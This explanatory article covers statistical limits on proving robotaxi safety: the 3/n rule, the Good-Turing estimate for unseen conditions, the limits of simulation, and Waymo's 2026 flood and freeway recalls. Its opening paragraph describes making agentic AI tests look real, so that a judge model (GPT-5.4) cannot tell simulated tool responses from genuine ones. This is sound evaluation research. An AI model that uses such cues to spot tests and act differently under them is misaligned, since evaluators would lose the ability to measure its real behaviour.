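Agentic tasks are harder to make realistic, because the tools must respond as they would in real work. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of this information. The researchers had refined the simulation against the same kind of judge, so a different or more capable model might still detect the difference.

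## From test results to a claim about overall risk

A company that has tested its car in heavy rain, in fog and on flooded roads still has to work out how often the car will crash in ordinary service. It can weight each result by the condition's share and add them up, but the sum also needs a term for the conditions that nobody tested:

overall collision rate = (share of condition 1 × collision rate in condition 1) + … + (share of unlisted conditions × collision rate in them).

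Many tests end without a single collision. The company then has no measured rate to put into the sum, only an upper limit.

### The limit after a test without failures

A car that drives for 3,000 hours in heavy rain without a collision could still have a collision rate above zero in those conditions. A car that averages one collision per 10,000 hours of heavy rain would pass the same test about three times in four.

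To find the limit, evaluators work out how high the rate could be before a test without failures would be surprising. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a system drives 3,000 hours in heavy rain without a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.001 collisions an hour in those conditions, because if the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would end without a collision. Heavy rain makes up 0.5% of driving hours, so it adds at most 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005 collisions to an average hour of driving, or one in 200,000 hours.

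If the test includes one collision, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two collisions to about 6.3/n. Evaluators also have to set the length of the test beforehand. If they keep driving until they have 3,000 hours in a row without a collision, and ignore the collisions before that, even a dangerous car will pass eventually.

The hours must also be independent. If the 3,000 hours come from 60 storms, and the car's safety depends mainly on the type of storm, the test is closer to 60 trials than to 3,000. The rule then shows only that the car fails in fewer than 5% of storms.

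Driving in heavy rain on purpose saves a lot of time, because a fleet driving at random would need 600,000 hours to get 3,000 hours of heavy rain. But ordinary driving, which makes up the other 99.5%, offers no such saving. To limit ordinary driving's contribution to the same 0.000005, the car needs 597,000 ordinary hours without a collision.

Evaluators who have both results can combine the hours instead of adding the two limits. The 3,000 rainy hours and 597,000 ordinary hours are in their natural proportions, so together they are equivalent to 600,000 random hours. The 3/n rule then gives an upper limit of 0.000005 on the overall rate, half the sum of the two limits.

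### Errors in the share

The contribution from heavy rain is proportional to its share, so any error in the share changes the contribution by the same factor. If heavy rain's true share is 1%, it could add 0.00001 collisions an hour instead of 0.000005. In a city where the share is 2%, it could add 0.00002.

The gauges in the earlier example recorded heavy rain in 44 of a year's 8,760 hours. If rainy hours occurred independently, the 95% interval for the share would run from about 0.35% to 0.65%. Rainy hours cluster in storms, so the real uncertainty is greater. Multiplying the upper limit of 0.65% by the upper limit on the failure rate in heavy rain gives a limit of 0.0000065 on rain's contribution to overall risk. An evaluator can guarantee only 92.5% confidence in this result, because the limit on the failure rate has a 5% chance of being too low and the limit on the share has a 2.5% chance.

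For heavy rain, the collision rate is the less certain of the two factors, since it could be anywhere from zero to 0.001. For much rarer conditions, the share can be the main uncertainty. A flood on a fast road might occur once in 10,000 hours of driving or once in 100,000, and a company with few records can't tell which. If the car were certain to crash in such a flood, the contribution would be 0.0001 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second.

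### Conditions missing from the list

Evaluators can estimate how often a car will meet a condition that isn't on their list, even though they don't know what it is. The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the conditions that have occurred only once:

probability that the next hour brings an unseen condition ≈ number of conditions seen exactly once / number of hours.

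This works because an hour picked at random from the log can be treated as if it hasn't happened yet. Its condition would be new if no other hour in the log had it. The proportion of hours whose condition was seen exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next hour will bring a new condition.

If a company assigns one condition to each of 10,000 logged hours, and 12 conditions occur in exactly one hour each, the estimated probability that another hour has a condition not yet in the log is 12 / 10,000 = 0.0012, or about one hour in 830. This estimate is rough. If another five conditions occurred in exactly two hours each, a standard formula gives a standard error of √(12 + 2 × 5) / 10,000, or about 0.0005.

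Nobody has tested the car in these unseen conditions, so the evaluators can't rule out that it would collide in every one of them. In that worst case, they would add 0.0012 collisions an hour, which is 240 times the limit for heavy rain. Doubling the rain test to 6,000 hours would barely change the total.

The worst case is too pessimistic if the car itself drove the 10,000 hours without a collision. The 3/n rule limits its overall collision rate to 0.0003 an hour, still 60 times the rain term. The evaluators can lower the limit further if they assume future new conditions will be no more dangerous than past ones. If the log contains 80 conditions, the car has met 80 new conditions without a collision, so it should collide in fewer than 3/80, or 3.75%, of new ones. Multiplying by 0.0012 gives about 0.000045 collisions an hour, nine times the rain term. But the assumption is doubtful, because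 conditions that take longer to appear may be more extreme.

The result also depends on how finely the company divides its conditions. It may have several examples of "flooded road", but if it splits that category by road speed and water depth, each example may be the only one of its kind. With enough detail, every hour is unique and the rule gives a probability of 1. Before counting, evaluators should therefore choose categories based on differences that could plausibly change how the car behaves.

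The rule also assumes that future driving will resemble the log, so it can't predict how many new conditions a fleet will meet in another city. In any case, a large fleet will soon encounter conditions that don't appear in a small log. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a situation that arises in one trip in 10 million will occur about once every 20 weeks.

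### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company needs

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

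Robotaxi fleets are now much larger. By the time of the flood recall, Waymo had data from 170 million fully autonomous miles, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would bring the limit on the injury rate down to the human rate.

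These totals apply only to the mix of conditions in which the cars drove. If a company keeps its cars off the road in storms while human drivers keep driving, its record looks better partly for that reason. A fair comparison needs human crash rates from the same places, hours and weather.

### Whether simulation counts as proof

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars are safe before release by test driving alone, and that they need other methods, including simulation. Supporters of simulation can add that it is often the only acceptable way to test a dangerous situation. Engineers can also repeat a simulated test for every new version of the software.

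A limit on failure probability calculated from simulated runs applies only to the conditions the simulator models, which is a reason not to treat simulation as proof. If a car passes 3,000 simulated floods, its failure probability in those floods is below 0.001. But if 2% of real floods involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a current that pushes the car sideways, the car could fail in every one of those floods. The limit for real floods is then about 0.021, and a million more runs would lower it only to about 0.02. Simulating a list of conditions also doesn't reveal which conditions are missing from the list.

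The plain runs that confirmed Feng and colleagues' weighted estimates don't remove this problem, because they used the same simulated traffic.

Simulation is convincing when it exposes a failure that engineers can reproduce, and it is useful for comparing versions of the software. To support a claim about risk, a company also needs real data on how often the tested condition occurs and how closely the simulated car's behaviour matches the real car's.

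### Software updates

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same system, so strictly, the count of test miles restarts after each software update. A fleet of cars that drives 3 million miles a week would need about 21 months to complete 275 million miles, and a company that updates its software every month would restart the count about 20 times in that period.

Most updates leave most of a car's behaviour unchanged, and engineers can check how much has changed by replaying old recordings. For example, they might feed the sensor data from the 3,000 hours of heavy rain into the new software and find that it makes different decisions in 30 of those hours. The old result is still good evidence about the rest. But the car could now collide in any of the 30, so the limit rises from 0.001 to about 0.011 collisions an hour until the engineers have examined them. Replaying can't show how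 other drivers would have reacted to the new decisions.

Even an update meant to fix a fault needs fresh evidence. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. All the affected cars had already received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether that update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

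### The San Antonio flood

The simulated scenes that Waymo presented in February 2026 included a flooded street. On 20 April, one of its cars encountered a real flood in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the empty car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek and that nobody was hurt.

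Waymo restricted its service the same day. It changed its weather controls and maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of floods on fast roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles. According to Waymo, the defect was that a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross.

The car's sensors and software detected the water, so a test that measured only how often the car missed a flood would have counted this case as a success. The failure was in what the car did next, and evaluators could have caught it only with a test that continued until the car had stopped or entered the water.

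No public record shows whether Waymo had tested this exact case, either in simulation or on a closed course. The recall report to NHTSA leaves the cause field blank and contains nothing about earlier tests. The Next Web attributed the failure to decision software that had no rule to stop for water in the car's path, but the recall report doesn't confirm this. Waymo may never have run such a test. If it did, the simulated car may have stopped when the real one didn't, or it may have slowed but driven on, and the evaluators judged that to be enough. Each explanation would call for a different change to Waymo's testing.

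In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA acknowledged the restrictions as an interim remedy and required Waymo to describe the final one in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). The restrictions failed on 20 May. An empty car drove onto a flooded road during storms, and Waymo halted its service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The car was in Atlanta, and Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding there had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo said such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring.

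CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that by September Waymo had changed the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, and had made its weather alerts respond faster. Service in San Antonio resumed that month and opened to all riders on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither report identifies these changes as the final remedy NHTSA had asked for.

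Flooding disrupted Waymo's robotaxis again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. One car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggested that the cars were unable or unwilling to drive through water. A car that does not enter a flood avoids the April failure, but it may block an ambulance if it stops in the middle of an intersection. Evaluators therefore have to count unsafe stops as well as cars that enter the water.

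### The recalls of June and November

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involved unusual road conditions instead of weather:

| Recall | Vehicles | Condition | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Flooded fast roads | Limits based on weather and maps | In development at the time |
| June | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | Limits on freeway driving | Installed 16–29 June |
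| November | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | In development |
| November | 4,488 | Police directing traffic by hand | Software update | Completed 6 November |

The June recall followed two groups of incidents, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

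The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and on 30 July it announced the return of its freeway service, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said that none caused a collision or an injury. The June update therefore did not eliminate the problem. We can't tell whether it reduced the rate, because the reports don't give the number of closed lanes that the cars passed before and after it. If the cars passed 100 closed lanes in May and 10,000 in the autumn, 11 incidents would be a much lower rate than the earlier seven.

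The other November recall followed a collision. The Straits Times reported that a car obeyed an officer's directions, but an obstruction then briefly hid the officer. Evaluators could have listed "officer directing traffic" as a condition, tested it with the officer in plain view throughout, and still missed the combination that caused the crash.

### What regulators accept

US regulators rely heavily on what happens after a car is on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act if a defect appears. Waymo's reports on the flood and June recalls contain no miss rates, simulation results or confidence limits. In its letter about the flood, NHTSA asked for a description of the final remedy but not for test results. NHTSA does check whether a remedy worked, as in the school-bus investigation, but that investigation began after further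 violations had occurred.

California requires permission beforehand. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Rivers reported that in November 2026 the department barred the company's cars from the state's freeways because it considered their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state. Neither decision required an exact estimate of the collision rate. A regulator can reasonably exclude a condition after repeated failures in it, without knowing how much that condition contributes to overall risk.

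The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle regulations has a more formal method. Its New Assessment/Test Method, first published in 2021, combines a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, audits of the manufacturer, and monitoring once the cars are in use. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but they have to show that their tools are credible. Under this method, even a very large number of simulated miles can't replace the other parts of the case for safety.

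The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, mention an indicative limit of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that its vehicle meets this limit. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, more than four times the distance in Waymo's data at the time of the flood recall. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new vehicle has to combine several kinds of evidence.

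### Restricting operation instead of passing the test

If a car fails a test in some condition, the company can improve the car or keep it out of that condition. Improving the car lowers its collision rate in the condition, while keeping it out lowers the condition's share of driving. Either change reduces the condition's contribution to overall risk.

For example, assume that one in every 100,000 hours of driving involves a flood on a fast road, and that the car drives into half of these floods. This adds 0.000005 failures an hour, the same as the limit for heavy rain. If restrictions keep the car off the road in 90% of these floods, the figure falls to 0.0000005. Engineers could get the same reduction by lowering the car's failure rate from 50% to 5%, but demonstrating this would require about 60 independent floods without a failure.

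A restriction can be easier to test, because evaluators can use old weather records alone, without a car. They can count how many past floods came after the warning that would have stopped the service. If 10 of 50 floods came without a warning, the restriction would have worked for only 80% of the floods. The Atlanta flood would have counted as a failure in this test. Floods that come without a warning are also likely to be sudden, and may be harder for the car than the average flood.

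Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before a series of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company said. Five days earlier, it had paused the service only after cars had become stuck.

Pausing the service lowers Waymo's own collision rate, but not necessarily the city's. Some passengers will stay at home, as San Francisco's mayor urged them to do that week, and others will travel through the same storm in human-driven cars. Whether the pause prevents collisions overall depends on how many people make each choice, and on whether the robotaxi or the human driver is safer in a flood.

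A company that always keeps its cars out of floods collects little evidence about how they handle flooded roads. Before it can lift that restriction, it needs evidence from closed courses, from simulations checked against how cars behave in real water, or from cars with a person ready to take over.
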